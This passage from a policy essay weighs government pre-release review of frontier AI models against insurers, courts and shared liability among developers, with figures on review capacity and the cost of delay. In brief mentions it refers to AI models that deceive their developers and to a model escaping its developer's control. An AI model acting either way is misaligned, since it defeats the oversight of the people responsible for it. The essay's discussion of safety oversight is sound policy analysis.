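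The point about staff is less persuasive, because the government is short of AI specialists too. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. By November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The NSA is much larger and is expert in hacking, but not necessarily in biology or in AI models that deceive their developers.

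The NSA would also be busy. If five developers each submitted a model every two months, it would have 30 reviews a year. At 30 days each, it would be working on two or three at any time, or about five if it always took the extension. The deadline protects developers from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by failing to act in time. A safer rule might let the agency ask a judge for more time when it had found a specific problem.

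Delay can be expensive, because a developer earns much of a model's revenue before competitors catch up. If a model would earn $6 billion over six months at the frontier, a 30-day review might cost its developer $1 billion. The public loses less, since customers can use another model in the meantime. If the review halved the hypothetical firm's risk for a year, it would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so it would be worthwhile if the delay cost society less than that. Ball adds that developers improve their safeguards by seeing how people use a model, which they can't do before releasing it. A limited release to a varied group of users could provide some of that experience.

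More seriously, the bill's review, like any check just before release, would come too late to prevent a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The bill's list of dangers also omits a model escaping its developer's control.

### Do officials have anything to lose?

A government as a whole has more at stake in a catastrophe than any insurer, because the victims are its citizens and it would have to organise the recovery. The officials who review a model have much less at stake. If they approve a dangerous model, they will probably have left office before it causes harm. If they delay a popular one, the company and its customers will complain immediately. After a disaster elsewhere, officials may instead block safe products, because nobody will blame them for the lost benefits.

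Officials may also answer to politicians with other priorities. According to the Associated Press, staff at the testing centre were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry this could lead the centre to alter or suppress findings to please the industry, although others think being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention.

Government reviewers therefore barely pass the test of having something to lose. Their advantage is that they can act before a catastrophe and don't need to collect damages afterwards. To use that power well, they would need specialists with secure jobs, a duty to publish at least a summary of each decision, and a court that could quickly overturn a bad one.

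### The new Congress

A lasting system of review needs a law, because a later president can cancel an executive order. Control of Congress changes in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

That makes stricter AI legislation more likely, but Trump can still veto it. If every member voted, Democrats would need at least 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so even one Trump was willing to sign would usually need some Republican support. Gottheimer's bill has a Republican co-sponsor, which may help. The Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act was reworking it in November and might go ahead without her Republican partner.

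Congressional committees can investigate without the president's agreement. Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents and could also demand the unpublished testing framework. Even if no law passed, hearings could show whether the June order had made any model safer.

### Matching the checker to the size of the harm

No single arrangement suits every size of accident. For the hypothetical firm and its four equally valuable rivals, the arrangements could fit together like this:

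| Size of harm | Who would have something to lose? | What would a certifier do? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $20 billion | An insurer, which pays the claims | Assess the developer on the insurer's behalf |
| $20 billion to $100 billion | The developer, which can still pay damages | Show a court whether the developer took proper care |
| $100 billion to $500 billion | Rival developers, under shared liability | Inspect each developer for the others without revealing its secrets |
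| Above $500 billion | The developer, if courts charge it for near misses. Officials have less to lose but can block a release. | Estimate how close a near miss came to disaster, and test models for government reviewers |

The boundaries would depend on the companies' value and the amount of insurance available. Near-miss damages could also help with smaller catastrophes, but they matter most when the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate in full.

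Certifiers would have work in every row, but for different clients. An insurer that loses money on a bad assessment has a reason to hire a strict certifier, at least for losses it can pay. Rivals who share the cost would want one too, as long as they could not use the inspection to harm a competitor. For the largest risks, certifiers could supply the specialists that the government lacks, if officials assigned the certifiers, paid them and could check their work.

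Developers still hire their own auditors. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that signatories of the White House accord have agreed to engage an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. A committee of each company's board is due to review compliance by the end of January. The auditors will not have to pay if they miss a risk that leads to a catastrophe.
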